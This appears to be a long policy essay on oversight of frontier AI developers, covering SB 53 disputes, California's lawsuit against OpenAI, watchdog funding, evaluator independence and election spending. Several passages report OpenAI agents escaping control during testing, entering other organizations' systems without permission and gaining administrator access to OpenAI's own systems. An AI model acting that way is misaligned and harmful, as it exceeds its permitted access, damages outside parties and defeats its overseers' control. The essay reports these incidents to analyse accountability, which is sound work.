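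According to *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026), the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking the law at least three times that year. The group looked for the tiers in the reports on the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September, and found none. The reports also had no sections corresponding to the four categories.

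OpenAI again said it was confident that it complied. It had assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework, which it described as the foundation of its approach, and rated Astra "critical" for cybersecurity, the highest level. It said the new document explains how those practices meet specific legal requirements. But the older framework has no category for loss of control, so an assessment under it can't fully replace the tiers. Astra's documentation discusses how well people can control the model and describes real-time monitoring for misbehavior, according to Capital's *OpenAI, acuzată că a încălcat de mai multe ori legea AI*. Without a tier, though, outsiders can't tell whether those are the precautions OpenAI had promised for a model like Astra.

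OpenAI may have assigned the tiers privately, which could satisfy a promise to assign them. But SB 53 also requires each model's report to summarize the catastrophic risk assessments the company made under its framework, and the law's definition of catastrophic risk includes a model evading its developer's control. The omission of loss of control is therefore the most serious of the four. The missing tier for harmful manipulation matters less because the definition doesn't list manipulation. These allegations look stronger than the one about Codex because they rest on a plain commitment and on documents that anyone can check.

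Even so, the possible penalties are small. If each missing tier for each of the three releases counted as a separate violation, the maximum would be $12 million.

Between the two sets of allegations, Calvin and Johnston both told Fortune (2026) that the prototype involved in the Hugging Face attack appeared to meet the Preparedness Framework's definition of "critical". The framework requires certain safeguards before development of such a model can continue. Calvin asked whether OpenAI disputed this. Outsiders couldn't settle the question because they had no access to the model.

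### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, eventually sued OpenAI over a different matter. He opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face attack in August and served a subpoena on 29 September (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). On 16 November he sued the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, and OpenAI Group PBC, the company it controls, in San Francisco Superior Court.

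Bonta makes two claims, neither under SB 53. The first is under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. He alleges that OpenAI misled the public about how safely it developed and tested its models, and let its agents enter other organizations' systems without permission. The second claim is public nuisance, an old doctrine about conduct that harms a whole community. The state argues that the damage unsafe testing could do to companies, public bodies and anyone who goes online outweighs its value to society.

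The California Attorney General's Office calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" in its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. It alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed earlier signs that agents had escaped, and that agents later gained administrator-level access to OpenAI's own critical systems. OpenAI had told the office that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Bonta has called Hugging Face "only one of 80 known incidents", but *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, in International Business Times UK, points out that these were cases OpenAI reported, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks.

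The state wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices, return any money or property it gained through unfair competition, and give up related profits. It also wants each defendant to pay $2,500 per violation. The size of the penalty depends on what counts as a violation. Each defendant would owe $200,000 if the court counted eighty incidents, or $2.5 billion if it counted a million misled customers.

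OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press that the suit singled out one company for a problem every major AI lab had identified. He pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published and the safeguards it had strengthened, and said the company would keep working constructively with Bonta's office. No court has yet ruled on the claims. Bonta had said in September that his office was also examining Anthropic, according to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*.

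Bonta's choice of laws makes sense, because under SB 53 he could seek capped penalties but not an order changing how a company tests its models. The law's reporting rules also did not cover the July attack, because nobody was hurt, and letting public-interest groups enforce the law would not have changed that. In August OpenAI itself asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

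The Midas Project made its allegations about loss of control two months before the lawsuit, but there is little sign that they prompted it. Bonta's investigation was already under way by then. The complaint's introduction relies on the attack, OpenAI's admissions to Bonta's office and a warning from current and former employees, and mentions no watchdog. Both the state and the Midas Project accuse OpenAI of failing to follow its own policies, but they could easily have reached that conclusion separately.

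The case also shows how much legal powers help, since no watchdog could have made OpenAI disclose the 80 losses of control. But even the Attorney General complains that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. A private group could also demand documents by suing, but usually only after finding enough evidence to file a plausible case.

### What groups can already do in court

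Groups can sue under ordinary law if they find someone a developer has harmed. In June 2026 the Tech Justice Law Project, a public-interest legal group, sued OpenAI and Altman on behalf of Michael Lines. *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) includes claims of defective design, failure to warn, negligence and unfair competition. But this approach works badly for preventing catastrophes, because a missing risk assessment has usually not injured anyone yet.

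Groups could also try suing under the Unfair Competition Law in their own names. Private plaintiffs must have lost money or property, and can't collect the $2,500 penalties. But in 2023 the California Supreme Court ruled in *California Medical Association v. Aetna* that an organization can qualify by spending resources to counter a practice that threatens its existing mission, as long as it doesn't spend them on the lawsuit itself. A watchdog that had diverted staff to correct a developer's misleading safety claims would have a serious argument that it meets this test, though it might lose. The developer would reply that the watchdog checks such claims anyway, and that the legislature reserved SB 53's penalties for the Attorney General.

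### OpenAI's subpoenas to nonprofits

Groups that challenge a frontier developer can face legal demands from it. In 2025, while defending itself against Elon Musk's lawsuit over its restructuring, OpenAI subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits that had criticized it. They included Encode, the Midas Project and the San Francisco Foundation, which had helped lead a petition against the restructuring.

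Calvin wrote that a sheriff's deputy delivered his subpoena at home while he and his wife were having dinner. Encode was trying to get SB 53 passed at the time, and the subpoena covered his private messages about the bill, including those with legislators and former OpenAI employees. He saw this as an attempt to intimidate critics by suggesting that Musk was behind them, and said that Musk had no part in Encode's work. Encode objected and didn't hand over documents.

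Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, gave a different account. Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk's position, which he said gave OpenAI good reason to ask who funded the group and whether it had coordinated with Musk. He described subpoenas as a normal part of litigation and said that deputies often deliver them. But Joshua Achiam, then OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great".

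Kwon has a point about funding, at least in Encode's case, because a group that asks a judge to side with one party should expect questions about its ties to that party. But this doesn't justify asking for messages about a state safety bill, which had little to do with whether OpenAI had broken its promises to Musk. The demand to the Midas Project was also very broad. Johnston said it covered every journalist, congressional office, former employee and member of the public the group had talked to about the restructuring.

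Johnston also said that insurers then refused to cover the Midas Project, and suggested that making a group uninsurable could silence it as effectively as intimidation. OpenAI may not have intended this, but the effect on a small organization is the same. A judge can narrow a subpoena that imposes an undue burden, but the group has to hire a lawyer to request this. If groups could sue developers directly, they would face such demands more often and have less reason to object, because a defendant can legitimately seek a plaintiff's files.

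### For and against a private right to sue

The main argument for a private right to sue is that otherwise only the attorney general can enforce SB 53, and the attorney general works for a state that benefits financially from the companies. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* reports that AI firms in California attracted $366 billion in venture capital in 2026, about half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, and that this investment helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus. Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI anyway, but a successor might be less willing to sue, and public-interest groups would then have no remedy.

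In May 2026, the coalition that had petitioned California Attorney General Rob Bonta over OpenAI's restructuring asked him to revisit the deal he had made, citing new evidence from the trial of Musk's lawsuit, according to the Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026). The coalition had to ask Bonta because it had no power to reopen the deal itself.

Attorneys general in other states provide some protection against regulatory capture, since capturing all of them would be hard. At least eight had sued OpenAI over harm from ChatGPT by November. Florida's suit, filed in June, also claims public nuisance and seeks up to $10,000 per violation, PPC Land (2026) reports. But none of these attorneys general can enforce California's SB 53.

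Critics expect that a private right to sue would lead to weak cases, and SB 53 would be especially vulnerable because companies write their own frameworks. If any group could sue over any promise, a cautious lawyer would advise a developer to make fewer and vaguer promises. The public could end up with less meaningful frameworks and more litigation over them. OpenAI's dispute with the Midas Project about the words "in conjunction with" suggests what such cases might look like. State safety standards that companies couldn't weaken, which California's expert group has proposed, would remove much of this problem.

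The number of weak cases also depends on who pays and what the winner gets. Suppose a group spends $2 million on a lawsuit that has a 30% chance of success, and the developer spends $10 million defending itself.

| Rule | Average result for the side that sues |
|---|---|
| Each side pays its own lawyers | Loses $2 million |
| The developer pays the group's lawyers if the group wins | Loses $1.4 million |
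| The loser pays both sides' lawyers | Loses $8.4 million |
| Each side pays its own lawyers, and a win brings $1,000 for each of a million users | Gains $298 million |

Under the first three rules, only a group that cares about the outcome would sue, and the third, which is common in Europe, would deter almost everyone. Under the fourth, a case with a 1% chance of success would still be worth $8 million on average, shared between users and lawyers. Developers would face many such cases and settle some just to end them. Damages make sense when people have suffered a loss, as in SB 243. For a missing safety assessment, it would be better to let groups seek court orders and recover their legal costs when they win, with any penalties going to the state.

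American environmental laws add two more protections that AI laws could copy. A group generally has to give 60 days' notice before it sues, and it can't sue if the government is already diligently prosecuting the same violation. Under such a rule, the Midas Project could have given notice in February 2026 and, if Bonta did nothing, asked a judge in April what OpenAI's framework required. A ruling might not have come before GPT-5.6, but the threat of a suit would have given OpenAI a reason to settle the wording. Bonta could also have stopped the suit by taking over the case.

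A federal version would be harder to write. Federal courts hear only plaintiffs who have suffered, or are about to suffer, a concrete injury, and Congress can't waive this requirement. The requirement doesn't bind California's courts, so a state law could let a watchdog sue before anyone was hurt.

A more modest reform would give groups the right to be told within, say, six months whether the Attorney General had found a violation. He would also have to publish his reasons once secrecy no longer served the investigation. This would cost the group almost nothing and might have settled the Codex dispute. It wouldn't help much against an official determined to protect a company, since he could write that he had found no violation. Only a lawsuit could overcome his refusal to act, and even with a generous rule on legal fees, a group would have to raise the first $2 million itself, because courts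 award fees only after a win.

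## How much money the groups have and where it comes from

A single lawsuit might cost a group $2 million, about a quarter of what METR, one of the best-funded AI evaluators, budgeted for 2025. Donors gave evaluators and some advocacy groups much more in 2026. A lot of that money comes from fortunes made in technology, including some made in AI. But grassroots campaigns still struggle to pay for the next few months.

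### Budgets, grants and pledges

Figures for these groups are easy to misread because they measure different things. A budget covers a year, a grant may cover several, and a commitment is money a donor has promised but may not have paid. In August 2026 METR announced that it had raised around $71 million in commitments in six months. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic's AI safety watchdog conflicted* converts this to an annual rate of $142 million, which makes METR seem far richer than it is. Impala's *MODEL EVALUATION AND THREAT RESEARCH INC*, a profile from a nonprofit data service, puts METR's 2025 operating budget at about $8.2 million. If METR spread the $71 million over three years, it would have about $24 million a year, or about three times its 2025 budget.

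Redwood Research is funded by a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving, according to *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026). Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is the largest funder in the field. In October it also gave $22.7 million to Epoch AI, a nonprofit that measures AI progress and lists each large donation it receives on its *Funders* page.

AVERI, the institute that proposed four levels of audit, had raised $7.5 million by its launch in January 2026 and wanted $13 million to pay for 14 staff, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*. The target is more than $900,000 per person, so it presumably covers more than one year.

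RAND (2024) announced that the Audacious Project, a group of philanthropists, had committed about $38 million to RAND and METR for joint work on testing frontier models. Longterm Wiki's *Funding Round* reports that the AI Now Institute, an advocacy group that criticizes the power of large AI companies, received $2 million in February 2026. Public First Action, which campaigns for AI safeguards, had raised more than $80 million by the end of June, a quarter of it in the last ten days, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026).

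| What the figure measures | Organization | Amount | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual budget | METR | $8.2 million | 2025 |
| Single grant | Redwood Research | $36 million | Reported September 2026 |
| Single grant | Epoch AI | $22.7 million | October 2026 |
| Single grant | AI Now Institute | $2 million | February 2026 |
| Commitments | METR | $71 million | Six months to August 2026 |
| Commitments | RAND and METR, jointly | $38 million | October 2024 |
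| Total raised | Public First Action | Over $80 million | June 2026 |
| Total raised | AVERI | $7.5 million | January 2026 |

The best-funded evaluators now have trouble spending their money. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, once wrote in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes* that hiring was METR's main constraint, and that hiring was limited by how much METR could raise, because AI companies paid so much. According to Business Standard, she said after the latest donations that METR was still struggling to find enough researchers. More donations won't quickly increase the number of people who can evaluate a frontier model.

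### What developers spend on lobbying and elections

Frontier developers spent fairly little on lobbying until recently. OpenAI reported spending $1.76 million on lobbying the US federal government in 2024, and Anthropic $720,000. Figures for lobbying in Brussels usually cover the whole digital industry, whose spending Corporate Europe Observatory put at €151 million a year in 2025, including about €10 million from Meta. METR's 2025 budget was larger than OpenAI's reported lobbying spending in 2024, but METR spends most of its money on research.

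Far more money has gone into elections. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) estimates that AI developers and a few leading figures gave over $180 million to super PACs and nonprofits before the 2026 midterms. Super PACs are committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates, and they must name their donors. The estimate includes gifts from opposing sides on regulation, with Anthropic on one side and OpenAI's leaders and investors on the other, so it doesn't measure what the industry spent against safety rules.

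Each side has a network of super PACs. Leading the Future, which started in August 2025, wants light federal regulation. Its main backers include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. Public First, the network around Public First Action, started a few months later to oppose it. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports the election results.

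| | Public First | Leading the Future |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Stricter rules for AI | Light federal rules |
| Midterm spending | Over $63 million, by its own count | At least $54 million |
| Spent on Alex Bores | $15 million for him | $8 million against him |
| Candidates elected to Congress | 10 of 17 | 41 of 48, with two races still uncalled |

So the side that wanted stricter rules spent more, contrary to the usual picture of poor campaigners facing a rich industry. But part of Public First's money came from Anthropic, which belongs to that industry. Leading the Future could also have spent more. It began with $140 million in commitments, and Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), summarizing an analysis by The Intercept, reports that it still had $34 million in cash shortly before the election.

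The success rates are also a poor guide to which network used its money better. Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats, who would probably have won without its help. Sledge (2026) calculates in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending went to contested general election races. Public First took on harder contests, including the one Bores lost.

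Both networks were small by the standards of American politics. Elon Musk spent more than $445 million on the election, and the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, Fairshake, spent $166 million.

### Where the groups' money comes from

Most charitable money for AI safety has long come from the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. In early 2025, *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities in AI safety* estimated that more than half of it came from their foundation, Good Ventures. Coefficient Giving advises on much of the foundation's giving. The share may have changed since, but the recent grants to Redwood and Epoch AI show that Coefficient Giving still supplies a lot of the money.

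METR has a wider range of donors, including the Audacious Project, Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation, the Pew Charitable Trusts and individuals from the trading firm Jane Street. The UK's AI Security Institute has also supported METR, and the European AI Office pays it for technical assistance, though the European contract provides only a small part of its income. A group that relied mainly on government contracts would find it harder to criticize the officials who award them.

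A separate set of donors supports groups that worry about inequality, jobs and corporate power. Ten foundations, including MacArthur, Ford and Omidyar Network, formed Humanity AI in October 2025 and planned to spend $500 million over five years. AI Now's $2 million came from this program. Humanity AI's spending would average $100 million a year, spread across education, culture and work as well as AI policy.

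The OpenAI Foundation could outspend all of them. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the foundation received a stake of about 26% in the company, then worth roughly $130 billion, and promised to give away $25 billion, partly for what it calls AI resilience. But the foundation also controls OpenAI, so a watchdog that took its money would depend on a major shareholder in a company it was supposed to watch.

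Employees of AI companies are another growing source of money. AVERI has taken donations from people at leading developers. Its founder, Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, told The Decoder that these donors "know where the bodies are buried" and want more accountability. That may well be true of people who give to an auditing institute, but many employees also own shares that would lose value if an audit went badly.

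Members would be the most independent source of income, but they provide little of these groups' funding. A watchdog whose 100,000 members each paid $50 a year would have $5 million, about 60% of METR's 2025 budget. Members can be fickle, but no single member could threaten the group by leaving. Unions already have this kind of income, though they need most of it to represent people at work.

Outside the West, independent groups may be unable to get even philanthropic money. ChinaTalk's *China's AI Safety Money Problem* reports that independent AI safety work in China has "basically no money", although the country has more than 500 billionaires. Chinese law puts charities under the leadership of the Communist Party, and the government prefers that they deliver services it has approved. A group set up to criticize Chinese developers or the officials who supervise them would have trouble finding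 a donor willing to take the risk.

### Groups that get little

Money for AI safety goes mainly to researchers and professional policy organizations. In November 2026, *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers* (Gates, 2026) collected accounts of grassroots groups and described the groups as "very underfunded" compared with the rest of the field. Most of the groups wrote their own summaries, which nobody had checked independently. Gates also founded a grassroots group, so both she and the groups have an interest in arguing for more funding.

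Individual groups' funding appeals are consistent with this. PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to frontier development, wrote in *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it* that its money would run out in October 2026. By the time of that appeal, it had run a campaign across 12 national groups and held a conference at the European Parliament. Its British branch had no funding beyond the middle of the year, and a reader commenting on *One year of PauseAI UK* asked whether the branch had a month to raise £25,000.

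Much larger grants are available for technical work. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 451* describes Project Tailwind, a Coefficient Giving program that offers up to $2 million to develop an idea for a new technical safety organization and up to $20 million to build it. One of the larger grants would be several hundred times the sum PauseAI UK's reader mentioned. According to the same post, some partisan organizations can't take certain kinds of institutional money and have to rely on small donors.

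Gates argues that lack of money also makes groups timid, because leaders who fear running out pass up ambitious opportunities. A donor might have other reasons for not giving. PauseAI's largest protest, in London in February 2026, drew about 300 people. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* cites an experiment with 3,467 British adults in which human extinction scored 14 out of 100 for making people willing to act, the lowest of the AI harms tested. More money might bring PauseAI a bigger crowd, or it might pay for more advertising of a message that moves few people to act.

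Funders' preferences also change. By early 2025 Good Ventures had stopped funding many Republican-leaning think tanks, outreach to high schools, and research on whether digital minds could be sentient, among other things. These groups could lose their main donor without doing anything wrong. When one fortune supplies more than half the money, a change in its owners' interests can remove a whole kind of group from the debate.

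### The money that may come from AI shares

Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, expects new AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy, four or five times what the Gates Foundation spends. His projection assumes that both Anthropic and OpenAI list their shares. Anthropic has now done so (Chen, 2026, *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*). Many of its employees can therefore sell shares and give the money away, or will soon be able to.

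Most of the $40 billion would go to causes other than AI. But if watchdogs, evaluators and advocacy groups received 1% of it, they would have $400 million a year, nearly 50 times METR's 2025 budget. The shortage of money that has kept them small could end within a few years, at least for groups the new donors like.

Leicht, in *The Flood*, worries that the money will reach too few organizations. Only a handful of AI safety groups in Washington have the contacts and committees to use large political donations, and they have little reason to help competitors get started. Leicht expects donors either to give heavily to this handful, which could provoke a backlash, or to hold back. The first outcome would be especially bad for Ayres and Braithwaite's contestability, because an incumbent group that had sold out would have far more money than any rival trying to replace it.

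The new donations would also rise and fall with the companies' share prices. Chen asked people in the field how likely Anthropic, OpenAI and their competitors were to lose about 80% of their value within two years, and one guessed that the chance was probably above 10%. Chen suspects that most large AI safety donors, including Moskovitz and the investor Jaan Tallinn, are heavily exposed to AI. If Berger's $40 billion also fell by 80%, the 1% for oversight would shrink from $400 million to $80 million.

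One of Chen's commenters suggested that this might not matter much, because AI would probably be less dangerous after a crash. That is plausible if investors stopped paying for larger models. But a developer short of cash might also cut its safety staff and rush out products while the groups watching it were laying off their own staff. A group could protect itself by asking donors for several years' funding in advance and keeping the money in something other than AI shares.

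### Donors who stay anonymous

Public First Action is the clearest case of an advocacy group that depends on a developer. Anthropic gave it $20 million in February and another $20 million in July (Anthropic, 2026). Both gifts are for public education and policy work, and the group may not use them to influence the election of any candidate. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also gave $1 million of his own money to the Public First super PAC, which can spend it on campaigns, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic CEO donated $1 million to AI regulation super PAC* (2026).

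A restriction like Anthropic's may have less effect than it appears to. Suppose a group has $40 million from other donors and plans to spend half on education and half on elections. If a company then gives it $20 million for education alone, the group can spend the whole $40 million on elections. Its election spending doubles, even though none of the company's money goes to a candidate. Whether this happened at Public First Action depends on what the group would have done without the gift, which outsiders can't know.

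American law lets nonprofits like Public First Action keep their donors secret, and most of its donors other than Anthropic are not publicly known. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* reports, based on disclosures early in the campaign, that the group had passed at least $5.5 million from donors other than Anthropic to its super PACs. The group would not name those donors. Six people, including two Anthropic researchers, had given to the super PACs openly. Public First Action had raised $80 million by the end of June, about three-quarters of it from donors other than Anthropic.

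Public First Action declined to comment on its donors as a matter of policy. Michael Cohen, an AI researcher at Berkeley who openly gave $500,000, told Transformer that the arrangement "seems pretty standard" and that he wanted to counteract the industry's political money. Some donors may fear for their jobs if their employer learns they fund campaigns against it. But the group lists accountability and transparency as its top priority for AI, and voters can't tell whether a company, its employees or its competitors paid for an advertisement when donors are hidden.

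Leading the Future named all its donors, as Transformer acknowledged, but Brockman and his wife gave as individuals, so OpenAI could say it was staying out of the midterms. The network later routed more than $30 million through newly created companies in Delaware, and a watchdog alleges that this broke federal disclosure rules. It also funds Build American AI, a nonprofit that doesn't disclose its donors.

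Nathan Leamer, the head of Build American AI, oversaw a $10 million advertising campaign for overriding state AI laws. When Transformer asked him about his organizations' finances for *The tech non-profit sending most of its money to the consultancy*, he answered that Transformer had itself taken money from groups such as Open Philanthropy. Transformer's parent, the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, has donors from the AI safety movement. Tani (2026), in *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism*, reports that Tarbell will give $10 million to newsrooms by the end of 2027. But Transformer criticized Public First Action's secrecy as readily as Leamer's, which would be surprising if its donors were using it to protect their allies.

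Public First Action's independence from Anthropic, its donor, is best judged by what it does when the two disagree. Both want stricter rules than Leading the Future does, so a campaign against that network is little evidence of the group's independence. If Anthropic supported a federal bill that overrode stronger state laws, and the group campaigned against the bill, it would seem much less likely that Anthropic's gifts had bought the group's support.

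### Who pays the evaluators

Evaluators that take no money from developers can still need their cooperation. METR has not accepted funding from AI companies, including for its inquiry at OpenAI. It also refuses donations from employees of frontier developers, or at their direction. It used to be open to gifts from these employees if they weren't senior decision-makers and the gifts made up less than half its funding. METR promises to disclose any conflicts of interest that it can't remove.

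METR does accept free use of the companies' models and calls this help significant. OpenAI provided roughly $400,000 of computing for the Hugging Face inquiry, worth about 5% of METR's 2025 budget. An evaluator without such help would have to do less or find another donor. The help would be less of a problem if a law required developers to provide it, because METR would have no reason to feel grateful.

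Other evaluators sign paid contracts with the companies they assess. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told Jefferson Public Radio that this risks repeating the mistakes of the bond-rating business. Before the 2008 financial crisis, companies that sold bonds could shop around for the rating they wanted, and agencies that were too strict lost customers.

Siegel-Singh proposes that companies and governments pay into a common pool to fund the evaluators, an idea Anthropic has endorsed. If five developers each contributed $20 million a year, a developer that disliked an evaluator's report would still owe its $20 million, so the evaluator would lose nothing by being honest. However, someone would have to assign the jobs to evaluators, and if company executives did so, they could still reward leniency.

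The researchers and evaluators who signed September's open letter suggested other protections. They want evaluators to keep full editorial control and to disclose and reduce their conflicts of interest. They also suggested that developers give several evaluation groups the same access as their own safety staff. An evaluator friendly to the developer would then have to explain why a competitor with the same evidence had reached a less favorable conclusion.

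Brundage hopes other customers will pay for audits too. An insurer that has to cover losses from an AI failure would want to know the real risk, and could refuse to insure a company without an independent evaluation. This works better for common accidents than for catastrophes, because an insurer can cap what it pays out and leave others to bear the remaining losses.

These proposals all need money, and in October developers were still largely writing the terms themselves. "To a degree, the problem, as always, is money," Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC.

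### The Anthropic shares behind a major donor

In September 2026, the writer Kevin Bass accused Anthropic and METR of a conflict of interest in a post that drew nearly 5 million views. He argued that Moskovitz's shares in Anthropic help fund Good Ventures and Coefficient Giving, that both organizations support METR, and that METR then gives Anthropic favorable reviews. Protos reported the accusation but didn't check whether it was true.

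Forbes reported that Moskovitz and Tuna moved an Anthropic stake into a nonprofit in early 2025, and later estimated that it was at most 0.8% of the company. At the $965 billion valuation Anthropic reached in May, 0.8% would be worth over $7 billion. Moskovitz replied that the shares are entirely in his foundation and bring him no personal benefit. Berger said that they did not go to Coefficient Giving. Coefficient Giving also has a family tie to Anthropic, since its co-founder Holden Karnofsky is married to Amodei's sister Daniela.

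Moskovitz's reply addresses the charge that he is enriching himself, but a foundation's staff can also care about its wealth. If an evaluator's report lowered Anthropic's value by 1%, a 0.8% stake would lose about $77 million, more than METR raised in commitments in six months. Staff who want to cure diseases or prevent AI accidents have an unselfish reason to hope the stake keeps its value.

The link to METR is much weaker. METR's published list of supporters doesn't name Good Ventures or Coefficient Giving, though it includes many unnamed donors and some pooled funds. METR has also criticized two of Anthropic's risk reports, which doesn't fit the accusation.

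Redwood is a clearer case of dependence, because Coefficient Giving pays for so much of its work. But when Redwood investigated OpenAI, the Anthropic shares would have given its funder a reason to welcome a harsh report, since OpenAI is Anthropic's main rival. A funder's investments could therefore make an evaluator too hard on one company as well as too soft on another. The simplest remedy would be for foundations that support evaluators to sell their shares in frontier developers, or at least disclose them. Good Ventures' latest tax filing groups private investments into general categories and doesn't mention Anthropic.

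### If two groups share a funder

In Ayres and Braithwaite's model, capturing a regulator and two groups at 1.5 each costs the firm 4.5, which is more than its gain of 4. If both groups depend on one funder who can make them drop a case, and the firm can win over that funder for 1.5, it pays 3 for the regulator and the funder and comes out ahead by 1.

| Who the firm must win over | Total cost | Profit from a gain of 4 |
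|---|---|---|
| Regulator and two independent groups | 4.5 | −0.5 |
| Regulator and one funder of both groups | 3 | 1 |
| Regulator, one funder of both groups, and a third group with its own money | 4.5 | −0.5 |

This is a test of the model's assumptions, and there is no evidence that any company has captured AI groups in this way. But the test shows why counting groups can be misleading. The firm's costs would not rise if ten more groups had the same funder, but a single group funded by its members' dues would restore the protection.

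The result also depends on how much it takes to win over the funder. Capture benefits the firm as long as that amount is below 2.5. A billionaire with no stake in the industry might be much harder to win over than a small charity struggling to pay its rent, in which case sharing a funder would make the groups safer from capture. If the funder owns shares in the firm, the amount could be below 1.5, because leniency would benefit both the funder and the firm.

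In practice, funders have less control than they do in the example. A group can publish its findings before a donor hears about them, and its staff may resign rather than suppress a report. But a funder can influence a group without giving orders if the group avoids topics that it thinks might jeopardize a grant renewal. Multi-year grants reduce this pressure, and so would a rule that no donor may provide more than, say, a quarter of a group's income.

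Redwood and Epoch AI both get large sums from Coefficient Giving, so financially they are not fully separate groups. METR and Redwood appear to have different main funders, which made them a better pair for the OpenAI inquiry. Coalitions need the same scrutiny because their members may share a funder. The Pro-Human AI Coalition has more than 50 member organizations, and its steering committee includes the philanthropic investor Omidyar and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk. Members may well disagree with Omidyar, but those that depend on it for money are not fully separate overseers.

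### When the poorer side wins

Spending often did not decide the 2026 elections. In the Democratic primary for a New York congressional seat, Public First spent nearly twice as much supporting Alex Bores, who wrote the state's RAISE Act, as Leading the Future spent opposing him, but he lost to Micah Lasher. Bores told The Intercept that the spending had at least drawn attention to AI. It also cost Leading the Future money from two major donors. Brockman canceled a second donation of $25 million after OpenAI employees objected, and the investor Ron Conway said he would not give again.

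Leading the Future spent more than $4.1 million backing Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate who lost in heavily Republican South Carolina. Guardrails Alliance, a much smaller group that opposes industry-backed candidates, spent just over $1 million against two House candidates, Jimmy Gomez and Aaron Flint. UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost* reports that both lost. A group with $1 million can evidently choose contests in which it isn't hopelessly outspent, though two races prove very little and AI was only one of many issues in them.

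Backing a winning candidate doesn't guarantee influence over them. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, the governor-elect of Florida, who then supported state AI rules that the group's donors oppose. Two-thirds of voters in an exit poll said AI would do society more harm than good, and politicians have reason to fear those voters more than they fear a super PAC.

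The industry's most striking defeats were over data centers, the warehouses of computers that AI needs. NDTV Profit counted 43 cities that voted on 3 November to restrict their construction. CNBC counted 41 ballot measures in 10 states, and voters opposed data centers in nearly all of them. The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota. Residents complained about electricity bills, water use and air pollution. They almost certainly had less money than the industry, since the companies that build data centers are among the richest in the world.

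The data center opponents had several advantages. A data center is easy to see, the people it affects live near each other, and voters don't need technical expertise to decide a ballot measure about one. Most importantly, the voters made the decision themselves. In Pennsylvania, a petition with just over 1,800 signatures was enough to stop one proposed data center without a vote. PauseAI, with its crowd of 300, was asking for something that no local official could grant.

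It is also easier to stop something than to start it. This helped the residents, but in Congress it helps the industry, because a bill usually needs 60 of 100 votes in the Senate. A network that wants to prevent new AI laws so needs only 41 senators to block them, while Public First needs those 60 votes, a majority of the House and a president who will sign.

Voting is even less suited to checking what a developer does inside its own systems. People in a small town can decide whether they want a data center, but they can't tell from the outside whether the models running in it have been evading their developer's controls. A group that wants to find out has to pay skilled people to investigate, even in years when AI isn't in the news.

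## What happened when public-interest groups were funded to take part

Governments have paid public-interest groups to take part in the oversight of other industries, usually because officials heard almost entirely from companies. The clearest evidence that this participation changes decisions comes from electricity regulation, where researchers can compare numerical outcomes across states.

### Who turns up when nobody pays

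Yackee and Yackee, in *A Bias Towards Business?* (2006), studied more than 30 American federal rules from 1994 to 2001 and almost 1,700 public comments on the drafts. They recorded whether commenters wanted more or less government involvement, and whether the final rule moved that way. Agencies tended to change the rules in the direction businesses wanted, especially when businesses sent a larger share of the comments. Other commenters had no detectable influence. However, these rules had attracted little public attention, and businesses would be expected to do best in such cases. Officials may also have already agreed with the businesses.

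Wagner, Barnes and Peters looked at an earlier stage in *Rulemaking in the Shade* (2011). They used the Environmental Protection Agency's files on 90 toxic air pollution rules to count the meetings, calls and letters before each draft. Industry averaged more than 80 contacts per rule, and public-interest groups averaged fewer than one. Some of this gap is harmless, because the agency needs facts about factories that only their owners have. But groups that first see a rule in draft have missed the period when it is easiest to change. Civil society groups had the same problem with the EU's Code of Practice for AI.

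The Center for Progressive Reform, an advocacy group, found a similar gap in more than 52,000 comments on five climate and energy rules. Experienced organizations submitted large amounts of information, while individuals and smaller groups had trouble taking part effectively.

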